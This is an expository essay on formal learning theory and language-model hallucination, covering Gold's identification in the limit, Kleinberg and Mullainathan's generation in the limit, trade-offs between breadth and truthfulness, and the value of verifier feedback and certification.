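Karbasi and colleagues regard their theorem as formal validation of experiments in which labelled errors helped. In one of these, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's internal states, using sentences marked correct or incorrect, and it clearly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities. But the classifier is useful because it can judge sentences that nobody has marked. The checklist cannot, so a theorem about the checklist does not explain why the classifier works. Gold's learner is a better comparison because it also draws conclusions about unmarked statements.

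Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs. The number depends heavily on the class of possible truth sets. In the at-most-one-false example, the learner can identify the truth set from a single statement marked false, although that statement may take a long time to appear. If any set of statements may be the truth set, the learner needs a separate label for every false statement.

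### Patching and generalising

Developers can correct a model the same way the checklist detects errors. Whenever a verifier marks one of the model's statements false, they delete that statement from what the model would say and change nothing else. If every statement eventually gets a label, they eventually delete each false one, but if there are infinitely many false statements, some remain at any given time.

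Suppose a statement is false exactly when its number is a multiple of some unknown m, where m is at least 2. Let m be 7, and let the labels arrive in numerical order. Gold's learner settles on the correct rule at the seventh label, because 7 is the only value of m that makes statements 1 to 6 true and statement 7 false. A patched model that began by asserting everything stops asserting statement 7, then 14, then 21. After a million labels it has stopped asserting 142,857 false statements, but it would still assert number 1,000,006 and infinitely many other false statements.

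Gold's learner does better here because it knows what form the errors take. If any set of statements may be the truth set, no learner can reliably beat patching. For any rule that predicts the next label from the labels so far, we can build a truth set that defeats it by giving each statement in turn the opposite of the label the rule predicts. A learner using that rule is wrong about every statement until it sees the label, so correcting its errors never stops it from making new ones. Even if a fair coin decides the truth of each statement instead, every rule is wrong about half of the new statements on average.

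In the at-most-one-false example, patching works as well as any other method because there is at most one error to remove. But developers who train a language model on rated answers can rate only a tiny fraction of what the model might say, so they depend on the training to improve its other answers too. Whether it does depends on how the errors are related, and more labels of the same kind will not necessarily settle the question.

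### What no computer program can learn

Gold's learner may be any rule, including one that no computer could follow. This matters for the class of all computable truth sets, those for which some program can decide whether each statement is true. There are only countably many programs, so the class is countable and identification by enumeration works in principle. But a program cannot carry it out, because no program can produce a list that covers all these truth sets and contains only programs that always give an answer.

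Gold proved that no other computable method succeeds either, even with complete and correct labels. Suppose that a computable learner could identify every computable truth set from labels in numerical order. The following procedure builds a truth set that the learner fails to identify.

1. Start with any finite run of labels, such as "statement 1 is true", and note the learner's guess.
2. Consider two ways to continue: every later statement is true, or every later statement is false. Both give computable truth sets, so the learner must eventually settle on the right guess in each case. These two guesses differ, so at least one of them is not the present guess.
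3. Extend the run with more and more "true" labels and, separately, with more and more "false" labels, until the learner's guess changes on one of the two. Step 2 guarantees that this will happen. Keep the extended run on which it happened.
4. Repeat the procedure from the longer run.

The runs grow into a complete labelling of all the statements, on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies the truth set. But the learner was meant to identify this truth set, because it is computable. A program can find the label of statement n by following the procedure until the run is long enough to include it.

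This kind of argument is called diagonalisation. It builds an object piece by piece so that each piece conflicts with one item in an infinite series, here one of the learner's guesses. Only the final point, about computability, requires the learner to be a program. If the learner follows a rule that no program can carry out, the procedure may produce an uncomputable truth set, which the learner was never meant to identify.

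A limit on computing time removes the obstacle. Zeugmann and Zilles present a theorem by Bārzdiņš and Freivalds which implies that, for any fixed, computable time limit, a computable learner can identify every function that programs can compute within that limit. The learner can go through the programs and drop those that exceed the limit. One computable learner can identify all the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. These include every function computable in polynomial or exponential time. The negative theorem is therefore a poor explanation for a model's mistakes about questions that a computer can answer in a reasonable time.

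### Allowing a few errors in each guess

In 1983, John Case and Carl Smith studied how much a computable learner gains from a weaker standard of success. One weaker standard lets the learner settle on a program that is wrong about a few statements. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, each additional error allowed in the final program makes further classes learnable, but even allowing any finite number of errors does not make the class of all computable functions learnable. Another standard lets the learner switch programs forever, provided that all of them are correct from some step on. Bārzdiņš proved that this is not enough either.

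The two relaxations together are enough. Case and Smith credit the logician Leo Harrington with discovering that a single computable learner can learn every computable function, in the sense that from some step on each of its guesses has only finitely many errors. For truth sets, the learner's guess after n labels is a program that judges statement x as follows. It runs the first n programs from a fixed list of all programs, giving each one x steps of computing time on each of the n labelled statements, and selects the first program that reproduces all n labels in that time. It then gives that program's answer for x. If no program qualifies, it answers "true".

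Let P be the first program on the list that is right about every statement. Each earlier program gives a wrong verdict or no verdict on some statement, so once n is large enough, none of them can reproduce all the labels. If x is also large enough, P has time to reproduce them, so the guess outputs P's verdict, which is correct. For the finitely many smaller values of x, P may run out of time and the verdict may be wrong.

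The next guess may contain different errors, and more of them. Bārzdiņš's result implies that Harrington's learner will keep making errors forever on some computable truth set. A learner can thus have only finitely many errors in each guess after some point and still never stop making errors.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used diagonalisation in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. In their formal world, a function f gives the one correct answer to each question. A model passes through a series of states as it trains on more and more questions with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, it answers at least one question wrongly.

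To find a suitable f, they draw up a table with a row for each state of each model and a column for each question. They then define the correct answer to question i as something other than the answer that state i gives, so every state is wrong about at least one question. The definition is not circular, even though the training data come from f, because the numbering ensures that a state's training data end before the question on which f contradicts it. If the correct answer to question i is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the first i states, then state i is wrong about question i and every later one, and so makes infinitely many errors. The argument covers any family of models that a program can list, including all models that run in polynomial time.

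The theorem guarantees a function on which the given models fail, but it does not show that this function describes anything people want to know. Xu and colleagues connect the two by saying that the formal world is part of the real one. That is not enough, because the function was built only to contradict the models. It is also computable, so another program gives the correct answer for every input.

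They do give some natural examples. A polynomial-time model cannot list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which is more than 10¹⁵ strings when n is 50. But a truthful model could decline to write out the list. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer, but in their discussion they treat refusals more leniently and concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong for some choice of f. As with patching, if f could be anything, no answer to a new question is guaranteed to be correct.

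Xu and colleagues also state that their main theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from outside sources such as databases, and that it does not account for errors on problems a model is computationally able to solve. A wrong date for a well-known battle is one such error.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that every computable model fails infinitely often on a single assignment of acceptable answers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Suzuki explains that this is because there are countably many computable models but uncountably many possible assignments. No program can produce acceptable answers to all the questions under this single assignment, since that program would itself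 be a computable model that never fails.

Suzuki and colleagues then ask how often a user would encounter an error. An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. If question n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, all the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million, so a model that is wrong only about those questions will almost never give a user a wrong answer. They prove that some training method can, with high probability, make the chance of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up. The method needs enough correct training data, and the questions in training and in use must come from the same distribution.

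Their proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. This pure patching learner succeeds because short questions eventually all appear in the data, and very long ones are rare. To cover all questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and spaces, it needs more than 10³⁰ examples according to the formula in the proof. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better, and they conclude that a practical theory needs stronger assumptions about language.

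The two papers do not disagree about whether correction must end in a model that says nothing false. Suzuki and colleagues grant that infinitely many errors can remain, but argue that errors with a tiny total probability are negligible, as engineers assume when they design data compression. They also say that whether such errors are negligible depends on the application. Their view is reasonable for a chatbot that answers everyday questions, but less so if a single rare error could do great harm.

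*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to the assumption that training data represent the situations in which people will use the model. It argues that errors are unavoidable in an open world because no finite past can guarantee correctness in an infinite future. The objection is fair, since memorised answers don't help with questions from a new distribution. But the general conclusion is too strong, because whether errors are unavoidable depends on what the learner can rule out. In the at-most-one-false example, once one statement is labelled false, every other statement on the infinite list must be true.

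### Truth sets outside the candidate class

That guarantee holds only if the truth set is one of the candidates. Suppose statements 5 and 9 are both false. When the learner sees statement 5 labeled false, it guesses K₅ and takes every other statement to be true. The label on statement 9 then rules out every remaining candidate, so the learner at least finds out that the truth set was not one of the candidates.

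With an infinite class, the learner may never get such a warning. Suppose a learner assumes that only finitely many statements are false, and always guesses that the false ones are exactly those marked false so far. If all the even-numbered statements are false, its guess is always wrong but still fits every label it has seen, so the learner cannot tell that it has become a patching learner.

Including more candidates as a precaution can make a learnable class unlearnable. Zeugmann and Zilles give an example from Bārzdiņš with two classes of computable functions. The first contains the functions whose values are zero from some point on, and a learner can identify them by assuming that all the values it has not seen are zero. The second contains functions whose first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function, so the learner only has to read that number. Each class is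 learnable on its own, but no computable learner can learn the union of the two, even if it may switch between correct programs forever.

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) considers a learner that assumes nothing about the truth set and has to choose from a fixed range of models. The training data are random and entirely true. The paper measures a model's hallucination rate, the probability that a statement it produces is false. In the comparable problem of approximating the distribution of the data, a learner can always do nearly as well as the best model in a finite range, up to a constant factor. Wu and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible for the hallucination rate, even with only two models.

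Their proof treats statements as points on a line from 0 to 1. Model A produces random points from the left half and model B from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, but only a large finite number of scattered points in the right half are true. Half of the training examples come from the left half and half from the scattered points. The other world is the mirror image. The examples look the same in both worlds unless a scattered point occurs twice, which is unlikely if there are enough of them. Yet in each world one model is always right, and the other is wrong with probability one. For any learner and any number of examples, there is a case in which the learner picks the wrong model with probability greater than one third.

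A verifier could resolve this case with one verdict on a random statement from model A. If the statement is true, we would choose A, and if it is false, we would choose B. The training examples show only what is true in the places they come from, while the verdict is about what the model itself would say. But a verdict only helps us choose among the available models. If both produced false statements, checking them would not make the better one truthful.

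Wu and colleagues also give a positive result for learners that can produce any distribution of statements. If the truth set belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, such a learner can, with high probability, bring the hallucination rate below any chosen level from true examples alone, and its output can be as varied as the source of the examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. It is 1 for the at-most-one-false class, because any one statement may be false but no two can be false together. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. The method finds a distribution that would rarely be wrong under any candidate truth set that fits the examples, although Wu and colleagues note that it is not computationally efficient.

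In the at-most-one-false example, a model can simply pick evenly among 1,000 statements, and its hallucination rate will be at most one in 1,000. If all the odd-numbered statements were false instead, the same model could be wrong half the time. Two statements marked false would refute its assumption that at most one is false, but true examples would never contradict it.

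## Saying only true things without knowing all of them

No learner can reliably find out from true statements alone whether the at-most-one-false list contains an error, but a learner can stop making errors without finding out. Suppose it always asserts the statement numbered one above the highest it has seen, so that after statements 3, 1 and 7 it asserts statement 8. If statement 5 is false, the learner asserts it only while 4 is the highest number it has seen. Higher numbers must eventually appear, and after that everything it asserts is true.

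### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan defined this more modest goal in general terms. They use Gold's game with positive examples, except that at each step the learner outputs a single statement instead of guessing the truth set K. The learner generates from K in the limit if, after some step t*, every output is true and has not yet appeared in the stream. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are correct. Every candidate truth set must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new true statements.

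They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable class of infinite candidates. The class needs no tell-tales or other special structure, so the theorem also covers the many classes that no algorithm can identify from positive examples.

A learner that takes statements from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples can keep asserting false ones, because a candidate that contains all of K and some false statements will always fit. In the at-most-one-false example, suppose K₀ is first on the list, the learner asserts the lowest-numbered statement it has not seen, and statement 5 is false. Once statements 1 to 4 have appeared, the learner asserts statement 5 at every step from then on.

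A more careful learner could assert only statements that all the remaining candidates share. This works if the class is finite, and the number of examples needed depends only on the class. Some groups of candidates may share only finitely many statements. Let m be the size of the largest such overlap. After m + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates share more than m statements, so they share infinitely many, and the learner can safely assert any of them. With infinitely many candidates, the remaining ones may share nothing new. After statements 1 to 40 in the example, every later statement is missing from at least one remaining candidate, so the learner has to risk an error to say anything new.

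### How the algorithm works

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates on the list and drops those that lack a statement already seen.
2. It calls a remaining candidate critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. It chooses the last critical candidate and outputs the lowest-numbered statement in it that has not yet appeared.

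Each critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it, so the last one is also the smallest.

Suppose that K is at position z on the list. The stream eventually rules out every earlier candidate that lacks a true statement. The earlier candidates that remain all contain K, so K is critical from then on. Once the learner has also reached position z, the last critical candidate is either K or a later one, and a later one can be critical only if it lies inside K. In both cases, the last critical candidate contains only true statements.

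In an example with the candidate list K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, statement 5 is false and the stream is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and so on. For the first five steps, K₀ is the only candidate the learner considers that fits the examples, and the learner outputs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. At step 6 it reaches K₅, which also fits the examples and lies inside K₀. It then outputs 8 and 9, and never asserts statement 5 again. If no statement is false and the adversary delays one statement after another, the last critical candidate may keep changing forever, but the learner's outputs are still true because every candidate lies inside K₀.

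To find the critical candidates, the learner has to know whether one infinite set lies inside another, which a program cannot always work out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing the candidates only on the first m statements. They raise m until the last candidate that is critical on those statements provides a new statement. As m grows, a candidate can stop being critical but cannot become critical again, so the chosen candidate changes fewer than t times and the search ends. The program only needs a way to check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate.

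A learner with a countable candidate class can therefore stop making false statements without receiving a single correction.

### The price in breadth

The learner may end up saying very little. Suppose that all the statements are true and that the learner always asserts the statement numbered one above the highest it has seen. If the stream is 10, 1, 100, 2, 1000, 3 and so on, the learner asserts statements 11, 101, 1001 and so on, only five of the first million. Generative-model researchers call this kind of narrowing "mode collapse". Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that their own algorithm starts out too broad, producing false statements, and may later narrow to ever smaller parts of the set of true statements. They asked whether every successful method has to give up breadth in this way, and the answer depends on how breadth is defined.

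Kalavasis and colleagues used the strictest meaning of breadth, in a setting where the examples arrive at random. In their sense, a model has breadth if the probability that it can produce every true statement outside its training data tends to one as the number of examples grows. They proved that if no learner can identify a class from positive examples, no model of a certain broad type can have this breadth without hallucinating.

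If a model could produce every unseen true statement and nothing false, its possible outputs and the examples would together make up exactly the truth set, K. A learner could then use this combined set in place of labels to identify K by going through the list of candidates, which is impossible for a class that no learner can identify.

This argument requires a way to decide whether the model could produce a given statement. For a model that builds text piece by piece, one can check whether each piece has a positive probability after the ones before it. But a standard language model gives every next piece some positive probability, so by this test it can produce every falsehood unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely pieces. The test also does not measure how often a false statement would appear.

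Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that no kind of model can achieve exact breadth in the at-most-one-false example. The adversary withholds one statement after another, the same strategy that defeats identification.

In this example, though, the conflict is over a single statement. A model that can produce every statement above the highest number seen eventually produces only true statements, and at any time it omits only finitely many true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues call this approximate breadth.

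Charikar and Pabbaraju proposed a different relaxation, exhaustive generation, which concerns what a model would produce if the stream stopped and the model continued by itself. From some step onwards, whenever the stream stops, only finitely many of the model's further statements may be false, and those statements, together with the examples and the model's earlier outputs, must include all of K. In the at-most-one-false example, a model can achieve this without using the evidence by asserting statements 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, because it then asserts every true statement and at most one false one.

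Even exhaustive generation is impossible for some simple classes. Suppose the statements are numbered by the integers, including the negative ones, and either all of them are true or only those from some number upwards are. The adversary presents statements 0, 1, 2, ... until the model, if shown nothing more, would assert only finitely many negative-numbered statements. This must happen eventually, because all the negative-numbered statements might be false. The adversary then presents −1 and more positive numbers until the model would assert only finitely many statements below −1, and continues in the same way. In the end the stream contains every statement, so all of them are true, yet at infinitely many steps the model would have left infinitely many true statements unsaid.

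Charikar and Pabbaraju also found the exact condition for exhaustive generation, a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Each candidate L must have a finite subset T such that any smaller candidate that contains T and lies inside L lacks only finitely many of L's statements. The at-most-one-false class meets this condition because each Kₙ lacks only one statement of K₀.

### Covering half of the truth

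Kleinberg and Wei measure breadth over the whole game. They put the true statements in a fixed order and ask what share of the first N the learner ever asserts before the adversary presents them. This share can rise and fall as N grows, and the lower density is the lowest level the share keeps returning to or approaching. The original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan has a lower density of zero in some cases. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of one eighth for every countable class, and in 2025 they improved the guarantee to one half.

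No learner can guarantee more than one half, even if it knows K from the start. The adversary can always present the lowest-numbered true statement that neither side has used yet, which leaves the learner with about every other one. The stream must also include the statements the learner has already asserted, but the adversary can add these at longer and longer intervals.

In the at-most-one-false example, a learner can reach one half by always asserting the lowest-numbered statement it has neither seen nor asserted. It makes at most one false assertion, so its errors eventually stop. By the time the learner and the adversary have used up the first N statements, they have had equally many turns, so the learner has asserted at least about half of those statements.

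This rule does not work if infinitely many statements are false. For the general case, Kleinberg and Wei use a learner that tracks what the first few remaining candidates have in common. As long as the evidence rules out none of them, the learner adds more candidates, which narrows the common part. When an example rules one out, the learner goes back to a wider common part that does not depend on that candidate. Kleinberg and Wei prove that from some step on, the common part lies inside K, and that it equals K at infinitely many steps, though the learner may never settle on K. Turning this into a guarantee of one half takes more work, because the steps where the common part equals K could be very far apart.

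The theorem also applies if the stream permanently omits some true statements. If the stream covers a share α of the truth set, measured by lower density, the learner can still cover at least α/2.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had suggested that successful text generation might require a loss of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei showed that the loss need not be total. Their result is consistent with the negative theorems, because a learner can assert half of all truths over an infinite game without ever becoming a model that could produce all of them.

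### What labelled errors restore

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner can achieve both breadth and truthfulness for every countable class if it also receives negative examples. With a complete stream of labelled examples, Gold's learner eventually identifies K, and a model can then produce all of K and nothing else.

In the at-most-one-false example, the model can assert everything except a statement that a verifier has marked false. It eventually asserts exactly the truth set, whichever candidate that is. But if statement 5 is false and its label arrives only at the three-billionth step, this broad model would assert statement 5 until then. A narrow model that receives only true statements might have stopped asserting it after five steps. Labels therefore let a model be both truthful and broad in the long run, but it still has to choose between the two until the labels it needs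 arrive.

In this theory, a learner with a countable candidate class can get rid of false statements without corrections, and corrections add breadth. By contrast, people who expect correction to make models truthful usually think of corrections as the way to get rid of false statements.

### Asking about particular statements

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem does not cover uncountable classes. A learner's class is uncountable whenever it leaves the truth of infinitely many statements completely open. For some of these classes, a learner can succeed with feedback but not without it, even when it only has to generate true statements.

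A fixed number of questions to a verifier never makes this difference, because the learner can answer them itself by treating anything the stream has not yet shown as false. This argument by Bai and colleagues needs some care because each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones. When the learner recalculates, a changed answer can replace all the questions that follow it, and the changes might conceivably never end.

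They do end, because an answer can change only from "false" to "true". The first question depends only on the examples that came before it, so it stays the same in every recalculation, and its answer changes at most once. After that, the second question is fixed too, and its answer changes at most once more, and so on. With i questions there can be at most 2ⁱ − 1 changes, which is seven for three questions. Once the changes have stopped, every remaining "false" is correct, since a true statement would have appeared by then. The learner then produces the same outputs as it would with a real verifier.

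Unlimited questions do add something, as this example adapted from the same paper shows. There are two infinite lists of statements, A and B. The learner knows that either every statement on A is true or all but finitely many on B are. Apart from this, any combination of true and false is possible.

Without a verifier, the adversary can defeat every learner:

1. It presents the statements on list B in order. If this went on forever, the truth set might contain nothing beyond what the adversary had presented, so the learner must at some point assert a statement from list B that has not yet appeared.
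2. The adversary leaves that statement out for good. It presents the next statement from list A and then continues with later statements from list B.
3. It repeats this whenever the learner asserts another new statement from list B.

The stream eventually includes all of list A, so the statements in it form a possible truth set. Every statement the adversary left out is false, and the learner has asserted infinitely many of them.

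The task is easy if the learner can ask unlimited questions. It asserts the statements on list A in order, asking whether each new one is true. If the answer is never "false", everything it asserts is true. If the answer is ever "false", it switches to list B and asserts those statements in order. In that case only finitely many statements on list B can be false, and the learner asserts each of them at most once. No fixed number of questions would be enough, because the first false statement on list A could be anywhere.

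### Hearing about each mistake

In this solution the learner asks only about statements it has just asserted. This is closer to ordinary correction, in which people check what a model has said. *Language Generation with Feedback* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2026) characterises the classes for which generation is possible when the learner finds out after each output whether it was a mistake. It also characterises generation with unlimited questions for learners that must name an infinite set of statements at each step.

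Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) restate the condition for learners that ask questions in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. The class must have a countable inner-cover, which is a list of infinite sets C₁, C₂, C₃, … such that every candidate contains at least one of them. The sets don't have to be candidates themselves. To use the cover, the learner asks about each statement in order and always names the first set on the list that contains no statement marked false.

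The same condition is sufficient for a learner whose only feedback is about its own mistakes. The learner asserts new statements from C₁ until it makes a mistake, then moves on to C₂, and so on. If it reaches a set that lies inside K, it makes no more mistakes. If it never reaches one, it stays on an earlier set and asserts only true statements from then on. In the at-most-one-false example, the even-numbered and the odd-numbered statements form a cover with two sets. The learner asserts even-numbered statements and switches to odd-numbered ones if one turns out to be false, so it makes at most one mistake. The 2026 paper *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* addresses the general problem of limiting the total number of mistakes by weighting the candidates.

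The condition is also necessary. Suppose a learner succeeds with mistake feedback. For each truth set K, there is some finite run of examples after which no further examples from K can cause a mistake. Otherwise the adversary could present all of K while causing infinitely many mistakes. After such a run, let the adversary present each of the learner's outputs as its next example. From then on the learner receives only "correct" verdicts, so its outputs depend only on the run and the verdicts it received during the run. Each output must be new, so together they form an infinite set inside K. There are only countably many finite runs with verdicts, so the sets obtained this way form a countable inner-cover.

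Every countable class of infinite candidates is its own inner-cover. The class of all infinite sets of statements has no inner-cover, because for any list C₁, C₂, C₃, …, some infinite truth set leaves out at least one member of each set on the list. So if the learner knows nothing about how the truths are related, hearing about every mistake is not enough, even for the modest goal of generation.

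Feedback also makes it safe to combine assumptions. If two classes each have a countable inner-cover, merging the two lists gives a cover for both classes together. Without feedback, combining them can fail. In the example with lists A and B, a learner could handle either possibility alone by going through the matching list, but it cannot handle both. Hanneke and colleagues report further results of this kind and find that generation with feedback can still work despite some false examples and a finite number of wrong verdicts.

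*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) examines the value of such verdicts in a related setting, where the learner answers a question each round and always sees one correct answer afterwards. Because a question may have several correct answers, this does not always reveal whether the learner's own answer was acceptable.

### Whether a narrow truthful model is enough

A model that generates in the limit may fall far short of what people expect correction to achieve. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates. The requirement to keep producing new statements excludes this model, but it still allows trivial ones. If every candidate truth set contains all correct sums, a model can generate in the limit from the first step, without any evidence, by printing 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. The sets in any realistic class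 will share some core of truths like this, so the theorem alone guarantees little more than trivial statements.

The guarantee of one half partly addresses this objection, but it depends on how the statements are numbered. If nine in ten statements on the list are sums, a learner that prints only sums can still cover close to half of the truth set. Density gives every statement equal weight, whereas people care much more about some than others.

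Users also choose the topic. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts. At each step, the adversary supplies the beginning of a statement and the learner must complete it. The learner can again succeed for every countable class, but only if every prompt has arbitrarily long true completions in every candidate. This condition allows the prompt "Here is a fact about numbers" but not a question with a short list of possible answers.

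The at-most-one-false example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose the model receives only true statements and must answer "true" or "false" whenever someone asks about a statement on the list. The adversary can withhold a statement and keep asking about it until the model answers "false", then present it and move on to another. The model is then either wrong about one statement forever or wrong about infinitely many in turn. It can avoid these errors only by declining to answer.

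The objection is therefore right about the claim in its usual form. Bill Gates predicted that models would learn to distinguish fact from fiction, but a model can stop saying false things without learning to make that distinction. Such a model is, strictly speaking, truthful, which may be enough for a task in which it can choose what to say. To answer every question about the list, it also needs evidence about false statements. With a complete stream of labelled examples, it can answer "true" unless a verifier has marked the statement false. It can then be wrong about at most one statement, and only until that statement's label arrives.

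## Converging without being able to tell

In the at-most-one-false example, Gold's learner guesses "all true" until a verifier marks a statement false. If the labels are complete and correct, it changes its guess at most once and ends on the right one. If statement 5 is false, its label settles which candidate is right. But if every statement is true, the learner is right from the start and no finite set of labels can confirm it. After "true" labels for statements 1 to 1,000,000, the evidence still fits K₁₀₀₀₀₀₁ and every later candidate, and another million "true" labels would rule out only another million candidates.

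The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Similarly, nothing signals that a model has made its last error.

### Confirming an error and excluding one

Learning theorists call a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is correct, finitely many observations eventually rule out every alternative. They call it refutable if, whenever it is wrong, finitely many observations eventually rule it out.

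Suppose a model would assert infinitely many different statements and verifiers check them one at a time. The hypothesis that the model makes a false statement is verifiable, because one verdict of "false" establishes it. The hypothesis that it makes no false statement is refutable by the same verdict but not verifiable, because any finite run of "true" verdicts could also come from a model whose first error comes later. This is why the checklist detector of Karbasi and colleagues is one-sided.

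The asymmetry comes from the difference between "or" and "and". A model makes an error if its first statement is false, or its second, or any later one, so one false statement is enough to verify that it errs, even if the list of statements is infinite. Verifying that it never errs would mean verifying that its first statement is true, and its second, and every later one, but we can verify only finitely many statements from a finite record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the same rules, which allow any number of "or"s but only finitely many "and"s, are the axioms for open sets in topology, the mathematics of continuity and nearness.

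The asymmetry disappears if the chain of "and"s is finite. An editor can vouch for a phrasebook of 500 sentences, but only after checking every one.

Developers who keep correcting a model might ask whether its errors will ever stop. Suppose they log every output and whether it was true. Any finite log could be followed by no more errors or by infinitely many, so no finite log can prove or disprove that the errors will stop. No rule can even decide the question in the limit, which would mean eventually settling on the right answer for every possible log. For any rule that takes the log so far and returns "yes" or "no", an adversary could supply true outputs until the rule returns "yes", then false ones until it returns "no", and so on. If the rule keeps switching, the log contains infinitely many errors, but the rule never settles on "no". If it stops switching, it has settled on the wrong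 answer.

A guarantee that the errors will stop must therefore come from something other than the log, such as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof about their learner. Background knowledge can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. The ornithologist can settle the question in the limit by changing the current guess whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far contradict it. Developers could do the same if they knew that the model's outputs were either all true or all false, with finitely many exceptions.

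### Procedures that may change their answer

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* introduced procedures that solve a problem without indicating when they have done so. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) counted a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses that, from some point on, are all correct and all the same. Putnam described a machine that prints a finite series of yeses and nos, the last of which is correct, though nobody can tell which one is the last. If we always accept the latest answer, Putnam wrote, we make finitely many mistakes and eventually get the right answer, but "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

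The halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever stop, is an example. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, but a trial-and-error procedure can run the program, answer "no" while it is running, and change to "yes" if it stops. Its "yes" is final and its "no" is provisional, just as "statement 5 is false" is final in the running example and "all true" is provisional.

Putnam also studied procedures with a fixed limit on how often they may change their answer. He proved that these procedures can decide exactly those properties that combine finitely many questions of the form "does this search ever succeed?" using "and", "or" and "not". Without a fixed limit, trial-and-error procedures can decide more, namely everything a computer could decide if given the correct answer to every halting question.

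A known limit on how many times a learner will need to change its guess can show that the learner has converged, but only once it has made that many changes. In the at-most-one-false example, the limit is one, so the guess is final after it has changed once. Until then, it might still have to change.

The limit also restricts what a learner may guess in the meantime. Suppose a learner guesses K₆ after five "true" labels. If the "true" labels continue, it must eventually switch to K₀, and if statement 900 then turns out to be false, it must switch again. To change its guess at most once, it must either guess K₀ or give no answer until a verifier finds an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as a case of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. It stresses that simplicity has no built-in connection with truth and only helps an inquirer avoid detours. The argument for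 assuming a list has no errors until one turns up therefore gives no reason to think it has none.

### One guess that must be right

In his 1967 article, Gold contrasted identification in the limit with two stricter goals. In finite identification, the learner has no time limit, but it must make a single guess, which must be correct. In fixed-time identification, it must also make that guess by a step specified in advance.

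A learner that may guess only once has to wait until the evidence excludes every other candidate. Finite identification from positive examples is therefore possible if and only if every candidate has a finite subset that no other candidate contains. This condition is much stronger than Angluin's, under which the subset only has to exclude smaller candidates. With labelled examples, every candidate needs a finite set of labelled examples that fits it and no other candidate.

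If exactly one statement on the list is false, positive examples never meet this condition, because any finite set of true statements fits infinitely many candidates. Labels meet it, because a single "false" label leaves only one candidate. If at most one statement is false, even labels are not enough, because no finite set of labels fits only K₀.

Gierasimczuk (2010), in *Knowing One's Limits*, connects the two kinds of identification with the logic of knowledge and belief. Finite identification leads to irrevocable knowledge, and identification in the limit leads to stable true belief. Gierasimczuk also shows that in some cases a computer program can finitely identify the truth set, but no program can always do so as soon as the evidence excludes every alternative. Finding a smallest set of examples that gives certainty is also hard. The problem is NP-complete, like many well-known scheduling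 and packing problems.

### Stable and certifiable generation

In October 2026, Mansouri and colleagues asked the same question about generation, where the learner only has to produce true statements. They noted that people who train models use training and validation scores to decide when a model is ready, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner never gets confirmation that it has succeeded. The comparison is loose because a validation score estimates from a sample how often a model errs, while the certificate that Mansouri and colleagues define rules out all errors.

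In their version of the game, the learner names an infinite set of statements at each step. This set corresponds to a saved version of a model, which can go on producing statements after training stops. They compare four goals, from the strictest to the weakest:

- **Uniform generation.** There is a fixed number i such that, for every truth set and every order of the evidence, the learner's set contains only true statements once i different examples have appeared.
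- **Certifiable generation.** The learner eventually issues a certificate. It may do so only if its set lies inside every candidate that fits the evidence.
- **Stable generation.** The learner's set eventually stops changing and contains only true statements.
- **Generation in the limit.** From some step on, the learner's set contains only true statements, but it may keep changing.

Each goal implies the next, but none of these implications holds in reverse. A uniform learner can issue a certificate after counting i examples. A learner with a certificate can stop changing its set, because further evidence only rules out candidates and so cannot make the certificate wrong. A stable learner is, by definition, correct from some step on.

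Certifiable generation is possible exactly when every candidate K has a finite subset T such that the candidates containing T share infinitely many statements. If this condition holds, the learner finds the statements shared by all remaining candidates at each step and certifies this set once it is infinite, which happens at the latest when all of T has appeared. If the condition fails for some K, the remaining candidates share only finitely many statements at every step while the learner receives examples from K, so it can never safely certify an infinite set.

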